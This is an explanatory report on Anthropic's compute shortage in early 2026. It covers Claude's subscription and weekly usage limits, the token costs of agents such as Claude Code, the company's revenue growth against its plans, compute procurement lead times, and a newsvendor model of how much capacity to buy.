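# Claude's compute shortage and usage limits in early 2026

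## Claude's plans, limits and the computing behind them

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, ran short of the computing capacity it needed to serve its users. From about February subscribers and developers faced tighter usage limits and periodic outages. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026), published on 23 April, traced the trouble back two months. Anthropic acknowledged on 20 April that growth had hurt reliability and performance for its free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. On 6 May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year but had seen 80-fold growth on an annualized basis. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that this was "the reason we have had difficulties with compute". The episode centred on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding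 agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits software over many calls to the model.

### Tokens, inference and compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are about three to four characters each, according to a rule of thumb in *Context Windows Aren't Memory*. Training produces the model, and running it to answer requests is called inference. Both use compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the power to run them. In May 2026 Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits*.

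Anthropic uses the same pool of chips to train models and to answer users, so a chip that is processing one subscriber's question is unavailable at that moment for training or for other users. In its S-1, the registration statement a company files with US regulators before selling shares, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes this phrase and Anthropic's admission that customer demand had consistently exceeded the compute available.

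The compute a question takes depends heavily on how much text comes with it. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the software has to send the conversation again each time. Anthropic's *Context windows* states that the input for each turn contains all the previous history plus the new message. This matters little in an ordinary chat, because the conversation is short and a person has to read and type between turns. An agent, however, works in a loop. The model outputs a request to open a file or run a test, and the program carries it out, appends the result and sends the whole conversation back for the next step without waiting for a person.

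In a made-up example, someone asks five questions of 100 tokens each and gets five answers of 400 tokens. Counting the rereading, the model takes in 5,500 tokens and writes 2,000, for a total of 7,500. Now suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 steps to fix a bug. Each step adds 500 tokens that the model writes and 1,500 that its tools return. The conversation ends up 110,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.95 million tokens because it reread the whole conversation at each step. Including its output, the agent has used almost 3 million tokens, about 400 times as many as the chat.

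In general, an agent that starts with *c* tokens and adds *a* tokens at each of *n* steps reads *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. If the agent in the example had finished in 25 steps, it would have read 850,000 tokens, less than a third as many.

Measurements on real tasks give even larger ratios. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, three of them Claude models, on 500 real software issues, four times each. The agents used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Part of that gap exists because repairing a code repository is a bigger job than answering a question about one, but the researchers attribute most of it to feeding the same context into the model again and again. They also found token use hard to predict. The issue that used the most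 tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, and when an agent repeated the same issue, its highest-usage run typically took twice as many tokens as its lowest.

Token counts overstate the burden on the chips. Reading takes much less computing than writing, as *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) points out, and prompt caching, which stores the processed form of earlier text, reduces the work of rereading further. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of bug repair, cached rereads made up 96% of Claude Code's input. At Anthropic's January 2026 prices for Opus 4.5, then its most capable model on general sale, the agent's task in the example would cost roughly $15.40 without caching and $2.70 with it, against 8 cents for the chat. With caching, the task therefore costs about 35 times as much as the chat, though it uses 400 times as many tokens. That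 is still a large difference for a seller whose customers pay by the month. The $2.70 estimate for this invented task is close to the $2.17 per bug that Claude Code averaged in *Beyond Accuracy*.

### What Anthropic sold at the start of 2026

Anthropic sold Claude by subscription and by the token. The table lists prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* page at the end of January and the company's estimates of how many short messages a plan allowed. The estimates come from *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* and *About Claude's Max Plan Usage*.

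| Plan | Price | Usage |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | At peak hours, at most a fifth of Pro's usage per session |
| Pro | $20 a month, or $200 a year | About 45 short messages per five hours; includes Claude Code |
| Max 5x | $100 a month | At least 225 short messages per five hours |
| Max 20x | $200 a month | At least 900 short messages per five hours |
| Team | $25 a month for a standard seat, $125 for a premium one; less with annual payment | More than Pro; a premium seat has five times the usage of a standard one |
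| Enterprise | By negotiation | Team features plus security and administrative controls |
| API | Opus 4.5: $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens | No monthly allowance; limits on tokens and requests per minute |

Anthropic had lowered the Team prices on 28 January and, as it announced in *Updates to Claude Team* (2026), included Claude Code with every seat. An older copy of the price page shows a premium seat at $150 and lists Claude Code only with that seat.

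The API, through which developers' own software calls Claude, charges for every token, so customers pay in proportion to their use. For subscriptions, however, the price page gave the Max allowances only as multiples of Pro's, and Anthropic warned that Pro's own limits "may vary depending on Claude's current capacity". It also reserved the right to add further caps at its discretion. Anthropic could therefore give subscribers less without changing a plan's price or name, and subscribers had no published number of tokens to check their allowance against.

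### The five-hour and weekly limits

Paying subscribers were subject to two usage limits at once. One applies to each five-hour session. As Anthropic now describes it, the session starts with the user's first message, and the full allowance returns five hours later. Someone who starts at nine in the morning and uses it all by half past ten has to wait until two in the afternoon. Website chats and Claude Code share the same allowance, so coding can use up what a subscriber would need for chat. Message length, conversation length, attached files and the choice of model all affect how quickly the allowance runs out.

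The weekly limit caps total use over seven days and is the newer of the two limits. *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, by pforret, dates the five-hour window to mid-2024, before Claude Code existed. The five-hour limit spreads out bursts of use but does little to restrain a program that runs continuously. A week has more than 33 five-hour windows, and a person at a keyboard might fill one or two a day, while an agent running in the background can fill them all.

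Anthropic announced the weekly limits on 28 July 2025, and they took effect on 28 August. In an email to subscribers, which the forum user tankenmate (2025) reposted in *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*, Anthropic cited the "unprecedented growth" of Claude Code and customers who shared accounts, resold access or ran Claude around the clock. It said all of these affected capacity for everyone, and it expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of users. One weekly cap applied to all use and another to Opus 4, the most expensive model at the time. By early 2026, according to pforret, Anthropic had dropped the Opus cap for users with access to Opus 4.5.

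Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a Pro subscriber could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with Sonnet 4, the mid-priced model, a Max 5x subscriber 140 to 280, and a Max 20x subscriber 240 to 480. A week has 168 hours, so the higher figures make sense only for people running several copies of Claude Code in parallel. The "20x" in Max 20x referred to usage per session compared with Pro, and the plan's weekly allowance was only about six times Pro's. Max 20x cost twice as much as Max 5x and gave about 1.7 times the weekly hours.

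The weekly limit exists because subscribers pay a flat fee. Until they reach a cap, another hour of Claude Code costs them nothing, but Anthropic has to supply the computing power for it. At API prices with caching, a $20 Pro subscription would pay for about seven of the agent tasks in the example above. The break-even point is higher because Anthropic's own costs are lower than its API prices, but each additional task still raises the company's costs without adding revenue.

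Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suit chat products because a typical user consumes a predictable, bounded number of tokens, and that agents break this assumption. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) explains that people can take in only so much data, while automated workloads have no such limit. In July 2025 Anthropic gave an extreme example, quoted in Willison (2025), of one user who had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". The company was presumably counting at API prices, which would make its actual loss smaller, but one such customer could still cost it as much as a hundred others pay.

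A subscriber who reached a cap could wait, move to a larger plan or pay for extra usage. Extra usage was billed by the amount used, as on the API, so heavy users paid for their own additional use. Not everyone accepted this reasoning. Al-Sibai's *Anthropic Users Melt Down After Company Institutes New Rate Limits* describes subscribers lamenting that the good times were over, and at least one who blamed heavy users for bringing the limits on themselves.

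### Plan limits, rate limits and overload

In early 2026, "Claude has stopped working" could refer to several different problems, and users often confused them with one another. Anthropic's *Error reference* for Claude Code distinguishes them by the message on the screen.

A subscriber who has used up a plan's allowance sees a notice that they have reached their session or weekly limit, and when it resets. Claude Code blocks further requests from that account until then, unless the user pays for more. The block affects only that account and can happen even when the servers are working normally.

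An API rate limit applies per minute to an organization's developer account. When the organization exceeds it, the API returns error 429. Before 6 May 2026, a developer on the entry tier could send Opus models 30,000 input tokens a minute, according to Shrivastava's *Anthropic hikes Claude usage limits for paid users post SpaceX compute deal*. Without caching, the agent in the example would exceed that limit with a single request at its twelfth step. An organization can avoid the error by sending less at once or qualifying for a higher tier. Subscribers could also get this error if an old API key on their computer sent their requests through a developer account without their noticing.

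Error 529 means that the API is "temporarily at capacity across all users", and Anthropic says the error does not count against a user's quota. Because capacity is separate for each model, switching from Opus to a smaller model may let the user continue working. Claude Code retries up to ten times before it shows the error, so a user may first notice only a long pause. In a full outage, requests fail whatever the user does, sometimes with error 500, the code for an unexpected fault inside Anthropic's systems.

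The error messages did not always make the cause clear. The 429 message read "this may be a temporary capacity issue", although according to the error reference the cause is the account's rate limit. Another message read that the server was temporarily limiting requests, with a note in brackets that this was not the user's usage limit.

Of the problems users complained about in 2026, a 529 error is direct evidence that demand had exceeded what the available servers could handle. An outage may also reflect a shortage of servers, but software faults cause outages too. A subscriber who reached a plan limit early could not tell from the message alone whether Anthropic had set the limit low or something was using it up unusually fast.

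### Timeline, January to May 2026

- 28 January: Anthropic cuts the price of Team seats.
- Late February: complaints about limits and outages begin to mount.
- 13 March: off-peak usage doubles for two weeks, under Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*.
- 26 March: Anthropic confirms tighter five-hour limits at peak hours.
- April: subscriptions stop covering OpenClaw and similar third-party tools, as Schmalbach recounts in *Anthropic is Preparing for IPO and We Should Be Worried*.
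- 20 April: Anthropic and Amazon announce a deal for up to five gigawatts of capacity.
- 23 April: Anthropic admits three engineering errors affecting Claude Code and says it will reset all subscribers' limits, Fortune (2026) reports.
- 6 May: Amodei gives his explanation; Anthropic announces a deal with SpaceX and doubles Claude Code's five-hour limits.
- 13 May: weekly Claude Code limits rise by 50%, under Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*.
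- 14 May: Axios reports a new monthly credit for third-party tools.

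## How fast demand grew and what 80x measured

Amodei's 80x is an annual growth rate that he extrapolated from a single quarter. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes the recording of the 6 May event, in which he said that revenue and usage had grown 80x per year in the first quarter "if you were to annualize it". He said Anthropic had planned for anything from slight growth to 10x, and he did not present 10x as a forecast.

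### What 80x a year means for one quarter

Annualizing assumes that a quarter's growth repeats four times in a row, so the yearly figure is the quarterly one raised to the fourth power. The fourth root of 80 is 2.99, so revenue and usage roughly tripled between the start of January and the end of March. The top of Anthropic's plan was tenfold growth over a year, or 1.78x a quarter. Demand at the end of March was therefore about 1.7 times the highest level Anthropic had planned for, a large overshoot for a company that has to reserve capacity well in advance.

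The gap was wider if Anthropic had bought capacity for a less optimistic scenario. According to traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, a condensed write-up of the same event, the company's scenarios started from no growth. Demand was three times the plan for that scenario.

VentureBeat put the overshoot at a factor of eight in a chart caption, which is 80 divided by 10. That would be right only if both rates had run for a full year. Usage doubles about every eight weeks at 80x a year and about every sixteen weeks at 10x, so the ratio between the two grows while both rates continue. It would have reached 2.8 by the end of June and eight by the end of December.

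Other reports misread the figure. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (2026) has the mistake in its title, although the article says the figure is annualized. Growing 80-fold in one quarter would have raised Anthropic's annualized revenue from about $9 billion to $720 billion. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reported 80-fold growth from a year earlier, but first-quarter revenue was about 12.6 times that of the first quarter of 2025.

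Amodei said he hoped Anthropic's pace of growth would not continue and that he would prefer "a mere 10x". He did not forecast 80-fold growth, although the New York Times, as Parekh quotes it in *AI*, ran the headline that Anthropic "could grow by 80 times this year".

### Run rate and booked revenue

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, fits what Amodei said. VentureBeat lists it at roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. At 80x annual growth, it would have risen from $9 billion to about $27 billion by the end of March, which is between the March and April figures. At the highest growth rate in the plan, it would have reached $16 billion by then, a level it passed between the February and March figures.

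This check is rough because the numbers are rounded and VentureBeat gives months without days. If $30 billion was the level at the end of March, the annualized rate would be more than 120x.

A run rate can also overstate a company's annual revenue. In its November filing, Anthropic says it calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times one month of subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). One busy month therefore raises the figure for the whole year. Anthropic warns that holidays can distort the figure and that it may include fees from customers the company later finds to have broken its rules.

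Booked revenue, the revenue a company records for a period under standard accounting rules, provides a separate test. The table combines quarterly figures from Ehsan and from Fortune (2026) with annual and half-year figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is that year's $4.585 billion minus the first three quarters. The last column shows what Anthropic would have booked if its run rate had grown smoothly from $9 billion, increasing tenfold a year.

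| Quarter | Booked revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Annualized growth | Revenue at the top of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.76x | 9.5x | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 1.48x | 4.7x | – |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.32x | 29x | $3.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.44x | 36x | $5.4 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.47x | 4.6x | $9.6 billion |

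Booked revenue grew at 29x a year in the first quarter, while the run rate grew at 80x. Both figures can be right because they compare different periods. The run rate figure compares the end of March with the end of December. The booked revenue figure compares all of January to March with all of October to December, so it lags when growth speeds up, as it did sharply here, from a pace of 4.7x. A run rate that climbed steadily from $9 billion to $27 billion would have produced about $4.1 billion in revenue during the quarter. Anthropic booked $4.73 billion, so there is no sign in the accounts that the run rate exaggerated the surge.

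The revenue figures also help to explain why Anthropic planned for no more than 10x growth. Revenue had grown 9.4x in 2024 and 11.9x in 2025, so 10x was about the company's usual rate and left no margin above it. In the last quarter of 2025, however, revenue was growing at less than half that rate, so planning for 10x would have looked ample.

Revenue was 1.6 times the top of the company's plan in the first quarter, 2.1 times in the second and 1.8 times in the third, so the overshoot peaked in the second quarter rather than the one Amodei described. Most of the growth that he called "too hard to handle" had happened by the time he spoke, but revenue was still moving further above the plan.

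Growth slowed sharply over the summer. Third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion annualized, and Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. If growth was steady within the quarter, the run rate rose about 10% in those three months. It then rose 14% in October alone, to $81 billion, a pace that would multiply it by about 4.9 over a year.

Observers disagree about why growth slowed. The blogger thezvi blamed a run of unpopular Opus releases, a strong rival model from OpenAI and perhaps the season, and expected growth to pick up again. Understanding AI suggested that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products might be nearing saturation. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* cited cheaper competitors, price cuts, and large customers such as Meta and Microsoft turning to their own tools. Price cuts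 lower revenue without lowering usage, so the load on Anthropic's chips may have grown faster than 4.6x a year. October's figures fit a summer lull better than saturation, though one month is weak evidence.

Business Standard also reports, citing someone who attended an investor presentation, that Anthropic expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of 2026. That would be about 12 times the level at the end of 2025, only a little above the top of the range Anthropic had planned for. The problem was that so much of the growth came in the first half of the year.

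### How well revenue tracks usage

Amodei gave a single figure for revenue and usage together, but the two can grow at different rates. Subscribers on a flat fee can use Claude more without paying more, and free users pay nothing. Anthropic's own engineers also pay nothing, and their use is substantial. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

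Most revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, whose spending tracks their computing use more closely than subscribers' spending does. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) divides the 2025 total into about $3.8 billion from usage fees and $789 million from subscriptions. But a dollar of usage fees does not buy a fixed amount of computing, because prices differ between models and between input, output and cached text. If customers switch to a more expensive model, revenue can rise with no change in the number of tokens.

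Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI has argued internally that this practice overstated the $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion.

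Anthropic's accounts suggest a smaller sum. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about 17% of revenue, which would come to about $5 billion of a $30 billion run rate. The objection also applies more to the size of the business than to its growth. In 2025 the fees were about 8% of revenue, so subtracting them in both periods would make growth about a tenth smaller, far too little to bring the first quarter back within the plan. The fees do not affect the load on the chips, since a request sent through Amazon takes as much computing as one sent directly.

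The most important limitation is that revenue measures only the demand Anthropic managed to serve. It excludes the spending lost when a developer gave up after an error, or when a subscriber who would have paid for more waited for a limit to reset. During a shortage, revenue growth therefore probably understates growth in demand.

### Where the demand came from

In its S-1, Anthropic attributes its growth to demand for the Claude models, adoption by businesses, and products for complex tasks such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. Cowork is an agent for office work other than programming. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

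The clearest growth figures are for Claude Code. VentureBeat reports that it reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its public launch in mid-2025, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Its weekly active users had doubled since 1 January, and business subscriptions had quadrupled. SemiAnalysis' *Claude Code is the inflection point* estimated early in the year that the tool was writing 4% of public commits, or saved code changes, on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their work. The estimate excludes private code, where most companies would use the tool.

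VentureBeat's own figures do not support its description of Anthropic's growth as largely "a single-product story". Claude Code's run rate had already reached $1 billion by about the end of 2025, and in February it was about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion, or roughly $2.5 billion. Claude Code therefore supplied at most about $1.5 billion of the $5 billion that Anthropic had added since the end of 2025. Much of the rest must have come through the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions customer service and the automation of routine tasks. Claude Code may still have accounted for a larger share of the computing load than of the revenue, because many of its users paid a flat fee.

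Business customers provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and their numbers rose quickly. In September 2025, Anthropic had more than 950 customers paying at least $100,000 a year. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports more than 1,500 at the end of 2025 and 11,900 by September 2026. The number paying over $1 million a year passed 1,000 in spring 2026, twice as many as in February. Uber and Netflix were among the companies that drove the increase.

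Existing customers were also spending far more. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention of about 900% for September 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900. Total twelve-month revenue grew about 13-fold in the same period. If the retention figure is typical of all customers, roughly 70% of the later revenue came from customers Anthropic already had. To spend that much more, they must have given Claude to more of their staff, used it for more tasks or run it for longer.

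Longer agent runs probably contributed to this, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic states in its filing that its agentic products use more computing than its other products, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). VentureBeat reported that the average developer using Claude Code was spending 20 hours a week with it by May. At the conference, Amodei described a move from single agents to teams in which some copies of Claude hand out work to others, so one person's request can start many runs at once. None of this measures how much the typical run lengthened in early 2026, and more users would have raised the load even if every run had stayed the same.

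Better models made this kind of work possible. Amodei said that Claude Code would not have worked in 2022 because the models were not strong enough. He also said that chat products were approaching saturation and that smarter models added less to them than to agents. If he is right, each stronger Opus model adds most to demand in the products that use the most computing. If thezvi is right that unpopular Opus releases held back growth in the third quarter, that is some evidence that demand depends on the models. But price cuts and new competitors arrived in the same months, and the quarterly totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

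For Cowork, the evidence is mainly Anthropic's own statement. Among customers worth at least $100,000 a year, the share using both the developer platform and at least one Anthropic application rose from around 30% in the last quarter of 2025 to more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026. Those applications include Claude Code and the ordinary chat program as well as Cowork.

Some of the demand came from distillation, in which developers train their own AI systems on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic told investors that distillation accounted for 5 to 7% of revenue and that it had cut this use back materially in the third quarter. Distillation was too small to explain the surge, though the cutback would have contributed to the slowdown.

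Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon affected demand in opposite ways. In March the US defence department declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred it from military work. Anthropic warned that this could cost it billions in revenue, and more than a hundred business customers reportedly expressed doubts about staying. VentureBeat says Anthropic still became more popular, but gives no figures for new sign-ups.

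Even a large influx of consumers would barely change the revenue figures. A million new Pro subscribers at $20 a month would add $240 million to the run rate, just over 1% of the roughly $18 billion that Anthropic added in the first quarter. The run rate had already reached $14 billion in February, so the March designation can't explain the growth up to that point. New consumers could still have worsened the shortage by adding to the load on the chips.

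## Why Anthropic could not add capacity in time

Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, as Tom's Hardware reports from the S-1, so it ordered most of its capacity for the first quarter of 2026 between about July 2024 and March 2025. It first released Claude Code in the first quarter of 2025, when its revenue was $376 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Anthropic therefore had to settle much of its capacity for early 2026 before it could know how popular Claude Code would be.

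### From forecast to working chips

Anthropic first estimates how much computing its customers will want a year or two later, and how much its researchers will need to train new models. It then signs a contract, often with a cloud company that owns both the chips and the data centre. Several of its large contracts set a minimum payment that Anthropic owes even if it leaves the capacity idle. Suppliers want that promise because they have to spend their own money first. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares Anthropic to a chain of stores that signs a lease before the mall exists, so that the developer can use the lease to get a bank loan for construction.

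The supplier then has to obtain chips, a building and electricity. It can work on all three at once, but cannot use the capacity until all three are ready. In spring 2026 all three were slow to obtain. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, complained of long waits for hardware and slow construction, and said that buyers had already claimed the power available through 2026.

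Power can also require the longest commitment. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of the sites Anthropic plans to use will have their own gas-fired generators, and that some of its power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years. Its chip leases with Broadcom run for five years, so Anthropic may have to keep paying for a site's electricity long after it has replaced the chips.

Once the hardware arrives, the supplier has to install and connect it, and the customer has to check that it works. Anthropic pays one supplier, Nscale, only as it accepts each delivery. Anthropic also has to run its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. According to the S-1, the software that assigns work among these chips took "years of significant investment to build" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

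Amodei has said that it takes "a year or two" to build or reserve a data centre, slightly longer than the 12 to 18 months in the S-1. Both figures cover the whole process, and capacity cannot be used until the slowest step is finished. A six-month delay in power therefore delays the capacity by six months, even if the chips arrive on time.

The wait is shorter when a supplier has already done most of this work. When Anthropic announced its Amazon deal on 20 April, it expected "meaningful compute in the next three months" and nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year. Even a three-month wait would last until July, about five months after the complaints began.

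When demand grows exponentially, a long wait for new capacity makes forecasting errors much larger. If a company plans for demand to grow 5x a year and it grows 10x, demand will be 1.4 times the plan after six months, twice the plan after a year, 2.8 times after 18 months and four times after two years.

Anthropic has since tried to postpone part of the decision through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and places them in data centres that other companies run for it. The strategy, according to the S-1, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are the AI chips). Anthropic can commit to a building on a rough forecast and choose the more expensive chips later, when it knows more about demand. The first of these sites opened only in 2026, too late to affect the orders that determined its capacity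 that spring.

### Renting at short notice

New data centres were a year or more away, so Anthropic's other option was to rent chips that were already running, but many other companies wanted them too. An hour on one of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips cost $4.08 in spring 2026, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier, according to a price index that The Decoder cites. CoreWeave, one of the largest publicly traded AI cloud companies, had raised its prices by more than 20% toward the end of 2025. It also raised the minimum contract for smaller customers from one year to three, so a smaller customer that needed extra chips only for spring 2026 would have to pay for them until 2029.

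OpenAI was also short of compute. It announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free compute for coding and business products built on a new model. The app and website would close on 26 April and the API in September. Traffic through OpenAI's main API had grown from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion by the end of March. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time looking for capacity the company could use soon, and that it had to decide which projects to shelve.

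Anthropic's main suppliers had reasons to keep chips for themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI products that compete with Claude, and Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

When compute prices rise, some capacity still goes to buyers who will pay more, so scarcity alone does not explain why Anthropic ran short. Anthropic later paid more itself, using $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. According to its amended S-1, this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports $18.8 billion of compute and infrastructure spending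 for the first nine months. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.9 billion for the third quarter, so short-term compute made up about half of that quarter's spending.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It has not published the premium it paid for the compute. If the premium was 48%, like the rise in Blackwell prices that spring, then buying late cost about $1.6 billion of the $5.0 billion, almost three times the quarter's loss.

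### Amodei's argument for caution

Three months before Amodei blamed growth for the shortage, he explained why Anthropic did not buy enough compute for every possible level of demand. He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview published on 13 February 2026. Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within perhaps one to three years, yet he described Anthropic as more careful than its competitors about buying compute. Patel asked him to reconcile the two positions, because he thought anyone who believed the forecast should want as big a data centre as possible.

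Amodei replied that he was much surer about when the technology would arrive than about when it would make money. Even a very capable model has to satisfy a customer's lawyers and security rules, and someone may have to rewrite the old software it works with. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue could come one or two years after the technology, or conceivably five.

He said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold each year and was roughly $10 billion, annualized, at the start of 2026. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to commit well in advance to $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He added that the company would also go bankrupt if the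 growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

Amodei's $800 billion example makes the business sound more fragile than it would be under his other figures. Later in the interview he described a simplified AI company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for serving customers, and has $150 billion in revenue. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would buy about $667 billion of compute. If revenue came in at $800 billion, it would still have $133 billion left after paying for the compute. But if revenue grew 5x a year for two years from $10 billion, it would reach only $250 billion, leaving the company $417 billion short in a single year. His argument therefore holds for a large error in the growth rate, which is easy to make two years ahead, but not for a 20% shortfall in revenue.

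Anthropic chose to buy enough compute for what Amodei called "pretty strong upside worlds" and accept that it might have to turn some demand away. In February he said its purchases "won't capture the full 10x a year", though he was mainly discussing capacity for 2027. In May he said that Anthropic had planned for growth of up to 10x. If its earlier orders also fell short of what 10x growth would require, the gap between demand and capacity in March 2026 was wider than a comparison with the 10x plan implies.

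### A model of the choice

Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose that a unit of compute costs *c*, and that it brings in revenue *p* if customers want it and nothing if they don't. Another unit is worth buying as long as *p* times the chance that customers will want it is more than *c*. The best quantity *Q* is then the one at which

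P(demand ≤ *Q*) = (*p* − *c*)/*p*

The right-hand side is the margin divided by the price. A seller with a high margin should buy more, because one missed sale costs it more than one idle unit does. Amodei made the same point when he called Anthropic's margins "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little".

In an illustrative example, a unit of compute costs $1 billion and can earn $3 billion, and demand is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 units. The margin is two-thirds of the price, so the company should buy the smallest amount that has at least a two-thirds chance of covering demand, which is 80 units.

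| Units bought | Expected profit | Chance of a loss | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $68 billion | 0% | 60% |
| 60 | $84 billion | 0% | 40% |
| 80 | $88 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | $80 billion | 20% | 0% |

Now suppose the company has no spare cash, so any loss puts it out of business. If it buys 80 units and demand is 20, it earns $60 billion and owes $80 billion. Buying 60 units removes that danger and lowers expected profit by only $4 billion. Risking a one-in-five chance of bankruptcy for an extra $4 billion makes sense only if the company's future is worth less than $20 billion. Almost any company of this size would buy 60, and it would then run short 40% of the time instead of 20%.

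With $20 billion in reserve, the company could survive the worst case and go back to buying 80 units. An AI company can also give idle chips to its researchers, which is another reason to buy more. But research doesn't bring in money to pay that year's bills, so it does little to prevent bankruptcy.

Being able to rent more later has the opposite effect. If the company could always get extra units for $2 billion each once it knew the demand, running short would cost it less, and its best first purchase would fall to 60 units even with no risk of ruin. But a surge in demand for AI tends to reach every company at once, as it did in spring 2026, so the extra units may then be expensive or unavailable.

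In this model a sensible buyer still runs short fairly often, so the shortage alone cannot show that Anthropic made a mistake.

### The case that Anthropic bought too little

Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic admits in its S-1 that it has underestimated its compute needs. It is harder to determine whether the company could have predicted them more accurately at the time.

Patel thought that Amodei's caution did not fit his forecasts. He argued that the world pays something like $50 trillion a year in wages, so even a few years' access to a country of geniuses would justify enormous spending. If existing companies were slow to adopt the technology, the geniuses could start companies or work on better AI. When Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would achieve much more than spending $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending a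 trillion. He said Amodei's conclusion would make sense coming from someone who thought such AI was still about ten years away.

Amodei replied that the industry was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, spending would reach trillions of dollars a year, roughly in line with his forecast. He said that no single company could have all of that compute, and that nobody could produce $10 trillion of it by mid-2027. He also argued that research has diminishing returns, so beyond a certain point the money is better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

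These replies are about 2027 and later, when the sums are far larger than in the early 2026 shortage. Anthropic's compute cost about $3.4 billion in the first quarter, so doubling its compute would have cost roughly another $3.4 billion. That looks affordable, since at the end of June Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

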